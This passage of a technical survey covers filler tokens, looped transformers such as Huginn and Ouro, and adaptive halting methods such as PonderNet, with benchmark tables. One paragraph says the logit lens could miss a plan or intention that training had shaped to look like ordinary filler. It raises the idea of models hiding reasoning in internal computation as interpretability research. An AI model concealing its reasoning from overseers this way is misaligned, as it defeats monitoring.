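| Sum of two facts | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| A letter in a name the model must look up | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Linked equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

DeepSeek V3 had gained only 1 to 2 points from filler in Greenblatt's tests, so the benefit depends heavily on the task. Filler before the question didn't help, as expected, because the mask stops those tokens from attending to the question. Scrambled counts and alphabets helped less than ordered ones. A newer model, Kimi K2.5, could also write its own filler. On the attempts where it did, 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 45.8%.

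Brauer and colleagues found that information from the question reaches the answer through the filler. In layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, the answer position normally gives up to 15.8% of its attention to the question. With filler, it gives 3 or 4% to the question and 13 to 18% to the filler. The filler positions in turn attend to the question and to one another.

The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts a vector from the middle of the model into a token as if the vector had come from the last layer. When DeepSeek V3 added two numerical facts, the first number showed up at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, the two numbers were usually there but the sum was not, which means the model had usually found the facts but failed to add them.

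When the model solved the equations with filler, the values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as without filler, but were spread over many positions. With a written chain, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The filler computation therefore looks like the usual single pass spread over more positions. This comparison uses averages for only one task, but the result matches the theory's prediction.

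#### Cache transplants

A value might be visible at the dots without the model using it. To test whether the model does use it, Brauer and colleagues moved the filler's part of the KV cache from one question to another. For example, one question might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93, and the other for Euler's plus 93. After the model processes both, the researchers replace the keys and values at the dots in the first question with those from the second, leaving the rest of the cache unchanged. If the model uses what is stored at the dots, its answer should move towards the one for Euler.

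With 100 dots, across 500 pairs of questions, the other question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible outputs, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. On the equations, the other answer rose from 236th to 15th place, and the model gave it 6.4% of the time. Complete swaps are probably rare because the model can still attend directly to the original question when it answers. But the contents of the dots affect the answer and are specific to the question, so a change in the model's general behaviour after a long gap wouldn't explain these results.

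When the model added two facts, the first number was readable at 12 particular filler positions. Transplanting only those positions had 93% of the effect of transplanting all the filler, while transplanting the others had little effect.

#### Decoding without the answer key

Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the hidden values without knowing what to look for. They applied the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the layers and subtracted the average over many questions, which removed tokens that always appear. They then added up the scores and kept the 50 tokens with the highest totals. They gave this list, without the question or the answer, to another language model and used it to guess what the first model had been computing.

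On questions that the first model got right, the best guesser found the intermediate values in 82 to 94% of cases, depending on the task and model. Without a guesser, the values were among the top two tokens in 35 to 85% of cases.

The higher range partly reflects the guesser's own knowledge. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, the guesser found both numbers 82% of the time. After the researchers replaced the two numbers in the list with random ones, the guesser still found both original numbers 39% of the time, presumably because the list also contained words such as the names of elements. The equations are a cleaner measure because their random numbers and meaningless variable names give no such clues. In the equations, the middle value was among the top two tokens 82% of the time, and the guesser added almost nothing.

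All of these tasks have intermediate values that a single word or number can name, and neither model had an incentive to hide them. The logit lens can detect only what resembles a token in the model's vocabulary, so it might miss a plan, an intention, or a computation that training had shaped to look like ordinary filler.

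## Looping the same layers

Running the same layers again can make a pass deeper, which filler tokens can't do. A looped transformer repeats its layers before it emits each token, and each repeat starts from the vectors the previous run produced.

### Input layers, a shared block and output layers

Many current designs have three parts, which Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, write as follows, with slightly different symbols:

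e = P(x)

zₜ₊₁ = B(W(zₜ, e)), for t = 0, 1, …, R − 1

output = C(z_R)

The input layers P, often called the prelude, run once on the token vectors x. The shared block B runs R times. The output layers C, called the coda, run once to produce the prediction. The state zₜ has one vector for each position and starts as either e or random numbers. Before each loop, W mixes the state with e, usually as a weighted sum. This step, called input injection, gives the block access to the question in every loop, so the state doesn't have to store a copy of it.

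Huang and colleagues trained a model with 8 input layers, a block of 12 layers that runs 8 times, and 8 output layers. It stores 28 layers and executes 8 + 12 × 8 + 8 = 112. A simpler design has no separate input or output layers and loops the whole stack.

Looping combines shared weights, a state that passes from one loop to the next, and sometimes a variable number of loops. Sharing weights saves memory but adds no depth, since a 112-layer transformer has the same depth whether or not its layers repeat. Every transformer already passes a state from layer to layer. Only a variable loop count lets the depth grow with the problem. If a model always runs four loops, its depth is fixed and the TC0 bound applies.

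The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer, introduced by Dehghani and colleagues in 2018. This model repeats a single block and lets each position stop after a different number of loops. *LoopCoder-v2* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of looping from this model. Under certain conditions, the Universal Transformer can compute anything a Turing machine can. In 2023, Giannou and colleagues showed that looping a fixed number of layers can emulate a general-purpose computer with its own instruction set. Liu Yang and colleagues then found that looped transformers can learn from examples in the prompt as well as standard transformers do, with less than a tenth of the parameters.

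### A logarithmic number of loops

Since merging in pairs takes about log₂(n) rounds, a looped transformer can solve the cup puzzle in about log₂(n) loops. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that the same approach works for all regular languages. Their transformer has a shared block of eight layers followed by nine output layers, and it handles every input length n if the block runs log₂(n) times, rounded up. For a thousand swaps, the block runs ten times, so the transformer executes 89 layers using the weights of only 17.

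Choosing which rules to merge is harder than merging them, because the block has the same weights in every loop but has to merge neighbours in the first loop, results two places apart in the second, and results four places apart in the third. It therefore has to compute from the state which positions should act next, which involves dividing position numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that seven layers can do such a division. The block also has to remove what is left over from each loop, because each layer adds its output to a position's vector instead of replacing what was there, and the leftovers would corrupt the next loop.

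If the rounds don't have to share weights, four layers per round plus five more are enough. A standard transformer with 32 layers can then track the ball through 64 swaps, and one with 80 layers through about 262,000. Merrill and Sabharwal give higher figures, 107 and 440,000, because they allow fractional rounds. The constructions make nearly the same assumptions as their earlier work on chain of thought.

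Looping a transformer's layers about log n times on an input of length n can let it solve problems outside TC0, provided TC0 and NC1 differ. Writing about log n tokens can't do this. Nor can extra width, since a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays in TC0 even if its vectors grow polynomially with n.

To find out whether training produces such solutions, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers without loops to combine rearrangements of five objects. They recorded the longest list of rearrangements that each model could combine with at least 95% accuracy. Adding about five layers at a fixed width doubled that length, while doubling the width at a fixed depth of six layers added only about seven rearrangements. Their fitted formulas give roughly 310 rearrangements for 24 layers, and roughly 30 for six layers at the greatest width they tried. These figures come from the best of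 several runs at each size, so a typical run would do worse. The experiment supports the claim about depth but doesn't test whether a looped model would learn the same procedure.

### Loops with padding

Some problems need more workspace than the input provides, such as deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of n points. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this problem with 17 input layers, a repeated block of two layers and one output layer. They add n³ blank tokens as workspace.

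Each blank stands for three points i, k and j. In the first layer of the block, each blank checks whether paths from i to k and from k to j have already been found. In the second layer, the position for the pair i and j attends to all its blanks and checks whether any k connects them. Each loop doubles the length of the paths that can be found, so log₂(n) loops are enough for a network of n points. A network of 1,000 points needs only ten loops, but a billion blanks.

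In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal proved the general version. With polynomially many blanks and on the order of (log n)ᵈ loops, transformers can solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ, the class of threshold circuits whose depth grows as (log n)ᵈ. Together, these classes for all values of d make up NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve quickly. Theorists generally believe that NC is smaller than P. If so, these transformers can't solve the conditional version of the cup puzzle, because the number of loops would have to grow faster than any power of log n.

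### Loops in place of written steps

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that a looped transformer can simulate T steps of chain of thought with T loops, if it also has positions to store the results. This simulation saves no serial steps, since each written step becomes a loop. Looping does save serial steps on problems such as the cup puzzle, where the model can merge steps in parallel.

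A model can also do both, running several loops for each token it writes. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, constructed transformers that simulate L steps of a queue machine (a relative of the Turing machine) for each written token. Compared with the same simulation without loops, the model writes only 1/L as many tokens and needs to attend only 1/L as far back. In the cup puzzle, this would be like writing the ball's place after every L swaps.

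Their construction keeps a separate cache for each loop, and the third loop at a new position reads only what the third loop stored at earlier positions. Anything the model will need later therefore has to be in the right loop's cache. Zhou and Lu arrange this by choosing suitable queue lengths. L can't exceed roughly a fixed root of the amount of memory the computation uses. The proof also assumes that the input is already in the cache in the required layout, and it doesn't count the computation needed to put it there.

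Zhou and Lu report no experiments, but they conjecture that such models would be hard to train when L is large, because next-token prediction gives no targets for the hidden steps. He et al. saw a similar failure in models without loops when they trained them to write only every second running result.

### Few layers against many

Saunshi and colleagues compared k layers looped L times with kL separate layers. Both execute the same number of layers, but the looped model has only 1/L as many layers to store. On small artificial tasks, the looped models did almost as well:

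| Task | One layer | One layer, looped | Separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 three-digit numbers | 0.0 | 99.6 (12 loops) | 100.0 (12 layers) |
| Following 32 links back through a string of letters | 49.0 | 99.5 (6 loops) | 99.6 (6 layers) |
| Symbolic grade-school problems | 24.5 | 73.2 (8 loops) | 73.2 (8 layers) |

They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of general text. The largest had 24 separate layers and 1 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The other columns give average accuracy in percent. Closed-book questions test stored facts, while open-book questions come with a passage. The "reasoning primitives" are small puzzles, such as giving the value of d after a = 1, b = 2, c = a, d = b.

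| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book | Open-book | Math word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, 2 loops | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, 6 loops | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

Looping four layers closed about half the gap to the 24-layer model on perplexity and stored facts, and about three quarters of it on math word problems. The looped models beat the 24-layer model on the primitives, which greater depth can't explain because both execute 24 layers. Repetition seems to steer training towards general procedures. Saunshi and colleagues tested this by training 24 separate layers with a penalty that made each group of four resemble the next. Perplexity hardly changed, but accuracy rose from 29.3%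 to 36.4% on math word problems and from 47.5% to 57.2% on the primitives.

### Huginn and Ouro

Two families of models brought looping to a larger scale. One is Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that Geiping and colleagues trained on 800 billion tokens in 2025. They varied the number of loops during training so that users could choose it later. Huginn has the three-part design with input injection and starts from a random state. Yang, Guo and colleagues report that its scores on reasoning benchmarks improve with more loops, up to about 50 loops, where it uses as much computation as a model with 50 billion parameters.

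Ouro loops its whole stack four times. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained a version with 24 layers and 1.4 billion parameters and another with 48 layers and 2.6 billion, both on 7.7 trillion tokens. They began with eight loops but went down to four after training became unstable. A learned gate can end the looping early, but these scores are for all four loops:

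| Benchmark | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| GSM8K | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH-500 | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that looping makes parameters two to three times as efficient. The saving is in memory, though, because with four loops the 1.4-billion-parameter model does about as much computation per token as a standard model with more than 5 billion parameters. The training data also differed. Ouro's last stage of pretraining included 90 billion tokens of questions and answers, some with worked reasoning, which may account for part of its large lead on MATH-500. After further training on long chains of thought, the smaller Ouro scored 46.3% on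 the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, against 51.3% for Qwen3 4B. The larger Ouro scored 50.3%, against 66.7% for Qwen3 8B.

Huang and colleagues trained all their models on the same 336 billion tokens to remove the difference in data. Their looped models store 28 layers (730 million parameters) and run 112. The last column shows a standard model with 112 separate layers and 2.9 billion parameters.

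| Benchmark | 28 layers, no loops | Whole stack looped, as in Ouro | Middle block looped | Middle block looped, with input injection | 112 layers, no loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29.1 | 55.0 | 62.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| MATH-500 | 12.8 | 20.8 | 32.8 | 29.2 | 47.6 |
| BBH | 34.4 | 45.8 | 48.3 | 54.9 | 55.9 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 35.2 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 47.4 | 51.1 |
| TriviaQA (stored facts) | 25.2 | 28.5 | 28.6 | 29.4 | 38.8 |

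Looping only the middle block worked better than looping all the layers, especially in mathematics. Input injection helped most on tasks where the model has to keep referring back to the prompt, such as programming to a specification, but it slightly lowered the mathematics scores. Starting from a random state did not consistently help. Every looped model did much better than the 28-layer model with the same number of parameters, but worse than the 112-layer model that uses the same amount of computation. On TriviaQA, looping closed less than a third of the gap between those two models.

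Looping compared more favorably in larger mixture-of-experts models, whose layers send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. With a quarter of the stored parameters and the same amount of computation, the looped model beat the standard one on GSM8K and matched it on MATH-500.

### Storing facts and combining them

Zhu and colleagues ran controlled tests of whether looping helps a model store more facts or use them better. For storage, they generated biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 invented people, each with five random attributes such as a birth date and an employer. Because the attributes were random, a model had to memorise them, and the researchers could calculate how many bits it had learned. Models with 1 to 40 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, whether they ran one loop or four.

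In one task, small models evaluated nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23 without writing any steps. On expressions with 24 operations, a model with three layers scored 11.0%, and one that looped three layers four times scored 92.2%. A model with twelve separate layers scored only 34.8% after the same amount of training, although it could in principle do everything the looped model did. In another task, the models answered three-hop questions about invented people, such as who teaches the instructor of someone's colleague. The looped models learned to do this from fewer examples than the standard ones.

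One likely reason is where a model stores its facts. A standard transformer might store the fact needed for the first hop in layer 20 and the fact needed for the second in layer 10. By the time it has the first answer, it has already passed the layer with the second fact. To answer every combination, it would have to store many facts twice. A looped model runs layer 10 again on the next loop. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that a looped model has less to learn in training, because it can use the same procedure for every hop.

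In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) studied such composed tasks with models they trained from scratch. In one test, models had to combine facts that had never been part of a composed question in training. In another, they had to complete more hops than any training question had required. Looped transformers could do both, but standard ones struggled. Running more loops when answering let the looped models complete more hops than they had trained on, but too many loops made their predictions worse, which limited how deep the compositions could go.

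### What one loop is worth

Running a block twice costs as much computation as running two separate blocks, so a developer who has enough memory could simply build the deeper model. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured what a developer gives up by looping instead. They trained 116 language models, all of which execute 20 layers. Two input layers and two output layers run once, and the 16 layer runs between them come from a shared block that runs 1, 2, 4 or 8 times. They then fitted one formula to all the results:

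loss = E + A(N₁ + rᵠN₂)^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

The loss is the average error in predicting held-out text. N₁ is the number of parameters that the model uses once, N₂ the number in the shared block, r the number of loops and D the number of training tokens. E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The exponent φ would be 1 if looping a block r times were as good as having r separate blocks, and 0 if the extra loops did nothing.

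The fit gave φ = 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.53. A block that runs four times is therefore equivalent to about 4^0.46 = 1.9 separate blocks. For example, a model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicts text about as well as a standard model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with 1 billion. The disadvantage persisted in a test that used about 20 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit.

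The value of φ depends on the design. Many developers save computation by training only the last few loops directly. This lowered φ to 0.38, although the models predicted text better because the saved computation allowed training on more tokens. Giving the state two parallel streams, which the model mixes between loops, raised φ to 0.65.

Predicting text mostly tests knowledge and style, so it may undervalue looping. Schwethelm and colleagues found a smaller disadvantage for looped models on benchmarks of stored facts and reading comprehension. On math word problems and reasoning primitives, they found no consistent difference between looped and standard models, though their models may have been too small to show a difference. They consider the question open. The advantage that Saunshi and colleagues found for looping on reasoning primitives at equal computation therefore still needs confirmation.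 The saving in stored parameters is much better established.

### Latency and cache memory

A loop can't start until the one before it has finished, so running the block R times takes R times as long. Each loop also produces its own keys and values, which multiplies the KV cache by R. At 16 bits per number, the smaller Ouro needs about 200 kilobytes of cache per token for one loop and 800 for four. For a text of 32,000 tokens, four loops need about 25 gigabytes, roughly nine times the size of the model's weights. Written reasoning also fills the cache, but by making the text longer.

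Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro can generate text without most of this cache. Keeping only the last loop's keys and values left the GSM8K score almost unchanged, at 78.9%, and lowered the MATH-500 score from 82.4% to 80.4%. Keeping only the first loop's keys and values reduced the GSM8K score to 18.7%. The model still needs a separate cache for each loop when it processes the prompt.

The parallel loop transformer reduces the extra memory and time that looping requires. All loops share the first loop's cache, and later loops add a small cache of their own for the last 64 tokens. Each position in loop 2 starts from the loop-1 result of the position before it. The model can then run loop 2 for one token alongside loop 1 for the next, so a token takes hardly longer than in a standard model. The newest token gains no depth this way, because its own content goes through the block only once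 before the model predicts what follows, while information from earlier tokens goes through more than once.

Yang, Guo and colleagues trained four such models for programming, each with 7 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. They differ only in the number of loops:

| Benchmark | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 43.0 | 64.4 | 27.6 | 22.4 |
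| LiveCodeBench | 27.4 | 35.4 | 28.6 | 24.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 81.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 | 76.8 |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 38.0 | 46.5 | 36.9 | 34.3 |

The second loop helped a lot, but a third removed the gain. Yang, Guo and colleagues attribute this to the shift between positions. Using a neighbour's state does about the same damage in every loop, while the benefit of another loop shrinks quickly after the second. That explanation wouldn't apply to ordinary looping, and Ouro improves up to its fourth loop, so the result doesn't show that two loops are best in general. The two-loop model also uses about twice as much computation as the one-loop model.

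Loops and written steps can work together. When Yang, Guo and colleagues trained the two-loop model to write out its reasoning, its LiveCodeBench score rose from 35.4% to 62.3%.

### More loops than in training

A looped model's accuracy usually peaks near the number of loops used in training, which limits how much a user can gain by running more loops on harder problems. The smaller Ouro scores 41.2% on MMLU with one loop, 60.4% with two and 67.5% with four, then slips to 64.5% with eight. The loss is larger when the model also writes long chains of thought, where errors can accumulate. On olympiad problems, the larger Ouro falls from 76.4% with four loops to 39.3% with eight.

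Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, looked for the cause in one-layer models that they trained to add four-digit numbers in four loops. The outcome depended mainly on where the layer rescales its vectors. If it rescales only the input to each operation, as most current language models do, every loop adds to the state and nothing shrinks it, so the vectors grow until they no longer resemble those from training. If it rescales the state itself, the vectors stay within bounds but settle on values that give wrong answers. Separate input and output layers made little difference. Varying the number of loops during training helped considerably but didn't remove the drift.

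Ideally, the state would reach the right answer and stay there. A state that the block leaves unchanged is called a fixed point. Near a fixed point, each loop multiplies a small error by the block's Jacobian matrix, J. The error shrinks to zero if the spectral radius of J, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. Yang, Han and colleagues' STARS method adds an estimate of the spectral radius to the training loss and varies the number of loops. With STARS, accuracy on the addition task stayed at 100% however many loops the model ran.

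On real mathematics, the method helped less. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks for the smaller Ouro:

| Training | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.5 | 67.4 | 55.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3 | 70.5 | 53.0 |
| STARS | 66.9 | 74.2 | 65.6 |

STARS halved the loss between four and eight loops but didn't eliminate it, even though the model had been fine-tuned with anywhere from 1 to 16 loops. Extra loops therefore don't yet improve looped language models' answers as dependably as the theory allows.

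## Deciding when to stop computing

A looped transformer that merges cup swaps in pairs needs three loops for eight swaps and ten for a thousand. Running ten loops every time would handle both lists but waste seven loops on the shorter one. A halting rule lets the number of steps depend on the input. The model can learn this rule in training, or its designers can have it stop when its outputs pass a simple test.

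### Adaptive computation time

Learning when to stop is difficult because the number of steps is a whole number. A small change to the weights usually doesn't change it, so training gets no useful gradient. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) presents a way around this problem. It uses recurrent networks, an older design that applies the same weights repeatedly, much as a looped transformer does.

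After each step, a small extra unit called a gate outputs a number between 0 and 1. The network stops as soon as the gate values add up to at least 0.99. Its output is a weighted average of the outputs from all the steps. Each step's weight is its gate value, except that the last step gets the remainder needed to make the weights add up to 1. Suppose the gate values are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The running total is 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and then 1.3, so the network stops at step 4. The last step's weight is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the four weights are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1.

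Without a charge for computing, the network would learn to run for as long as possible. Graves therefore added a ponder cost to the training loss:

loss = prediction error + τ(N + R)

N is the number of steps, R is the remainder and τ sets the penalty on computing. In the example, the ponder cost is 4 + 0.1 = 4.1.

Training treats the number of steps, N, as a constant and can only reduce the remainder, R. Raising the third gate from 0.5 to 0.58 lowers the cost slightly, from 4.1 to 4.02. At 0.6, the total reaches 1 a step earlier, so the remainder becomes 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the cost drops to 3 + 0.6 = 3.6. The gradient doesn't include this drop, although the cost is meant to save steps. The gradient is also zero for the fourth gate. *PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) therefore describes it as biased.

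Graves tested the method on the parity of vectors with 64 entries. Networks that took one step had an error rate of almost 40%, while those with adaptive computation had less than 5% when τ was 0.03 or lower. The results were sensitive to τ, and he found no obvious way to choose it.

He also tried a smoother penalty, the average stopping step when each gate's value is treated as the probability of stopping, but the networks learned to keep it low without stopping early. They set the first gate just below the threshold, which gave step 1 nearly all the weight, and then kept computing. They made the vectors at the last step so large that these dominated the weighted average of the vectors despite their small weight.

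### PonderNet

Banino and colleagues made the smoother cost work by changing what the network averages. In PonderNet, the gate value λₙ is the probability of stopping at step n if the network hasn't stopped earlier. The overall probability of stopping at step n is

pₙ = λₙ(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ₋₁)

The same four gates now give different weights:

| Step | Gate | Probability of reaching the step | Probability of stopping there | Graves's weight |
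|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.315 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.315 | 0.126 | 0.1 |

The remaining probability, 0.189, belongs to later steps. If the network can take only four steps, step 4 also gets this remainder, which brings its total to 0.315.

The training loss is

loss = Σ pₙ · errorₙ + β · KL(p ‖ prior)

Each step makes its own prediction, and the loss averages their errors, so oversized vectors at the last step don't lower the loss. The probabilities also change smoothly with every gate, so the gradient has no hidden jumps.

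The second term uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to pull the stopping probabilities towards a geometric distribution chosen in advance, called the prior. If the prior has a 0.2 chance of stopping at each step reached, the probability of stopping is 0.2 at step 1, 0.16 at step 2 and 0.128 at step 3, and the average is five steps. The prior gives shorter computations more probability but leaves some on every length, so the model continues to run for different numbers of steps during training.

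The network doesn't have to match the prior. When the prior averaged ten steps, the network learned to use about three for parity. It failed only when the prior averaged close to one. In another test, Banino and colleagues trained on vectors with up to 48 nonzero entries and tested on vectors with 49 to 96. PonderNet's average rose to five steps and its answers were almost perfect, while Graves's method did no better than chance.

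### Stopping each token separately

The Universal Transformer applies Graves's stopping rule at each position. Banino and colleagues tested it on bAbI, a set of 20 simple question-answering tasks, against the same architecture with PonderNet's rule. Both versions solved all 20 tasks, but the one with Graves's rule took 10,161 steps and the one with PonderNet's took 1,658.

Ouro's gate uses PonderNet's formula, and a token stops once its total stopping probability reaches a threshold that the user can set. Zhu and colleagues explain that such a gate tends to put nearly all its probability on the last loop. Later loops usually predict a little better, so training shifts probability towards them. They then count for more in the loss and improve further, so training shifts still more probability to them. To prevent this, the loss includes an entropy term that rewards spreading the probability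 over several loops. This is equivalent to the second term of PonderNet's loss with a uniform prior, which does not favour stopping early.

Zhu and colleagues then freeze the rest of the model and train the gate on whether looping has been helping. The target probability of continuing is σ(50(I − 0.005)), where I is how much the latest loop lowered the loss and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. If the loss fell by 0.1, the target is 0.99. If it didn't fall, the target is still 0.44, so this training pushes the gate strongly towards continuing but only weakly towards stopping.

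Huginn, which has no gate, stops working on a token when successive steps predict almost the same next-token probabilities. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) gives the threshold as a KL divergence of 0.0005.

Mixture-of-Recursions (Bae et al., 2025) uses a router that scores tokens and sends a fixed share of them to the next loop. If the share is half, 50 of 100 tokens get another loop even when all 100 are easy. This makes the amount of compute predictable, but a token's depth depends on the other tokens as well as its own difficulty.

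Stopping early works only if the earlier loops produce usable predictions. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) reports that Nanbeige-4.2-3B, which normally runs two loops and has no early exit, produced degenerate text and scored zero when it ran only one loop.

*LoopFormer* (Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi, 2026) lets the user choose the number of loops for the whole text. Each loop receives as extra inputs how far the computation has got and how large a step to take, so a four-loop run can take larger steps than an eight-loop run. In training, shorter runs learn to match the full run's result. A comparison model with simple early exits had a perplexity of 11.66 after four loops and 11.60 after eight, so its last four loops barely improved its predictions. LoopFormer reached 10.28 after eight loops.

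### Budgets for written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning also has to decide when to stop. The marker that ends the reasoning is a token in the vocabulary, so the probability of writing it works much like PonderNet's gate. Reinforcement learning adjusts this probability, but there is no equivalent of the ponder cost unless developers also penalise length.

Users can also influence the length of the chain. Many commercial models have an effort setting that typically makes chains longer or shorter without fixing their length. A token budget is stricter because the software cuts off the reasoning at the limit. Users can match either setting to a problem only if they already know how hard it is, though the model can still stop before the limit.

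In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues shortened and lengthened a model's chains of thought. To shorten a chain, they inserted the end marker early, which forced the model to answer. To lengthen it, they suppressed the marker and added the word "Wait", after which the model continued and sometimes corrected itself. Lengthening chains this way raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30. Aggarwal and Welleck's L1 (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to train the model to follow a length given in the prompt.

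*Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how a larger token budget affects accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and raised the limit from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose by 1.79 points for each doubling of computation, then levelled off at 12.0% when they extended the limit to 32,000.

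### Do harder inputs get more steps?

Learned gates respond to difficulty. Graves's network took more steps at spaces between words and at the ends of sentences, where the next character is hard to predict, but the extra steps did not improve accuracy much.

Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, found the same combination in small looped models that evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 23. The gates gave later loops more probability on expressions with more operations, but models without gates did better. Every loop in those models was trained to predict the answer, with fixed loss weights that favoured early loops. After training, a rule that stopped the computation when the most likely answer was far enough ahead of the second most likely reached 95% accuracy with 1.4 loops on average and 99% with about 1.6. A simple gate trained with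 the same preference for early loops needed 2.8 loops to reach 95% and never reached 98%.

To find the cause, Popescu and colleagues froze the trained models and fitted new gates to them. New gates worked well on a model trained without one, but on a model trained with a gate they did no better than the original gate. The original gate was therefore good enough, and the problem was in the model's intermediate results. During training, a gate also sets how much each loop's error counts, so loops it rarely selects are trained little.

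The number of loops used in training affects compute, and it can also affect how reliably models handle inputs longer than those they trained on. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained models to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 60. When the loop count always equalled the number of digits, only some training runs produced models that could add the longer numbers. Varying the count at random by up to five loops made the runs more consistent and raised typical accuracy. Varying it by up to ten kept the runs consistent, but accuracy was somewhat lower than with five.

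Most tokens in language models benefit little from extra loops. You et al. fine-tuned Qwen3 to run as a two-loop model of Ouro's design. The second loop changed the prediction loss by at most 0.001 on 52% of tokens and made it worse on another 22%, so only about a quarter benefited. Pagadala cites a 2026 study by Olszowiec et al. with a similar result. In most of the eight looped models they examined, the large majority of tokens already had their final top prediction after the first loop, and Ouro's gate stopped computation well after the prediction had stopped changing.

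### Adaptive stopping against a fixed count

The evidence so far is mixed on whether halting rules beat giving every token the same number of loops, though a good rule should do so easily if so many loops are unnecessary. On MMLU, Zhu and colleagues report about 66% accuracy for the smaller Ouro model when its specially trained gate averages 2.5 loops. Using two loops for every question gives 60.4% and using three gives 66.7%, so splitting the questions evenly at random between two and three would also average 2.5 loops and give about 63.6%. The trained gate is clearly better than that, but the gate from ordinary pretraining is barely better, at about 64%. A simple halting rule based on how much the hidden state is still changing came within one or two points of the trained gate.

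*Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller advantage when the model has to write whole answers. On both GSM8K and IFEval, a test of following instructions, adaptive stopping improved accuracy by less than 0.6 points over a fixed loop count at the same average. The gain was this small even though adaptive stopping had two unrealistic advantages. Its thresholds came from the test questions, and later tokens could read keys and values from loops that earlier tokens had supposedly skipped.

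A gate's predicted number of loops can also be far from the number the model runs. With PonderNet's probabilities from the table and a maximum of four steps, the average stopping step is 2.8. But the probability of stopping within three steps is only 0.685, so a rule that waits for this total to reach 0.9 runs all four. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) found this gap in models they trained with up to eight loops. The table gives the figures for models with 370 million parameters.

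| Training | Average loops predicted by the gate | Average loops per token | Loops for a batch of 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction from the average of all loops | 3.7 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| A prediction from every loop, with a strong prior | 4.1 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

The first model stops at a total probability of 90% and the second at 30%. Lowering the first model's threshold doesn't solve the problem because, like Graves's networks, the model learned to predict from an average over all its loops. Its predictions become much worse when it has to use an early result. Training every loop to predict fixes this, but in these experiments this training also needed a strong prior towards early stopping.

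At the same average number of loops, the second kind of model predicted text slightly better than a model with no gate. To measure how much of this gain came from giving the right tokens more loops, Wu and colleagues shuffled the loop counts among the tokens. This removed about two fifths of the lead for a model with 140 million parameters. Much of the rest came from the weakness of the model with no gate, which had rarely been trained with so few loops. None of the gated models beat a model trained to run about three loops every time.

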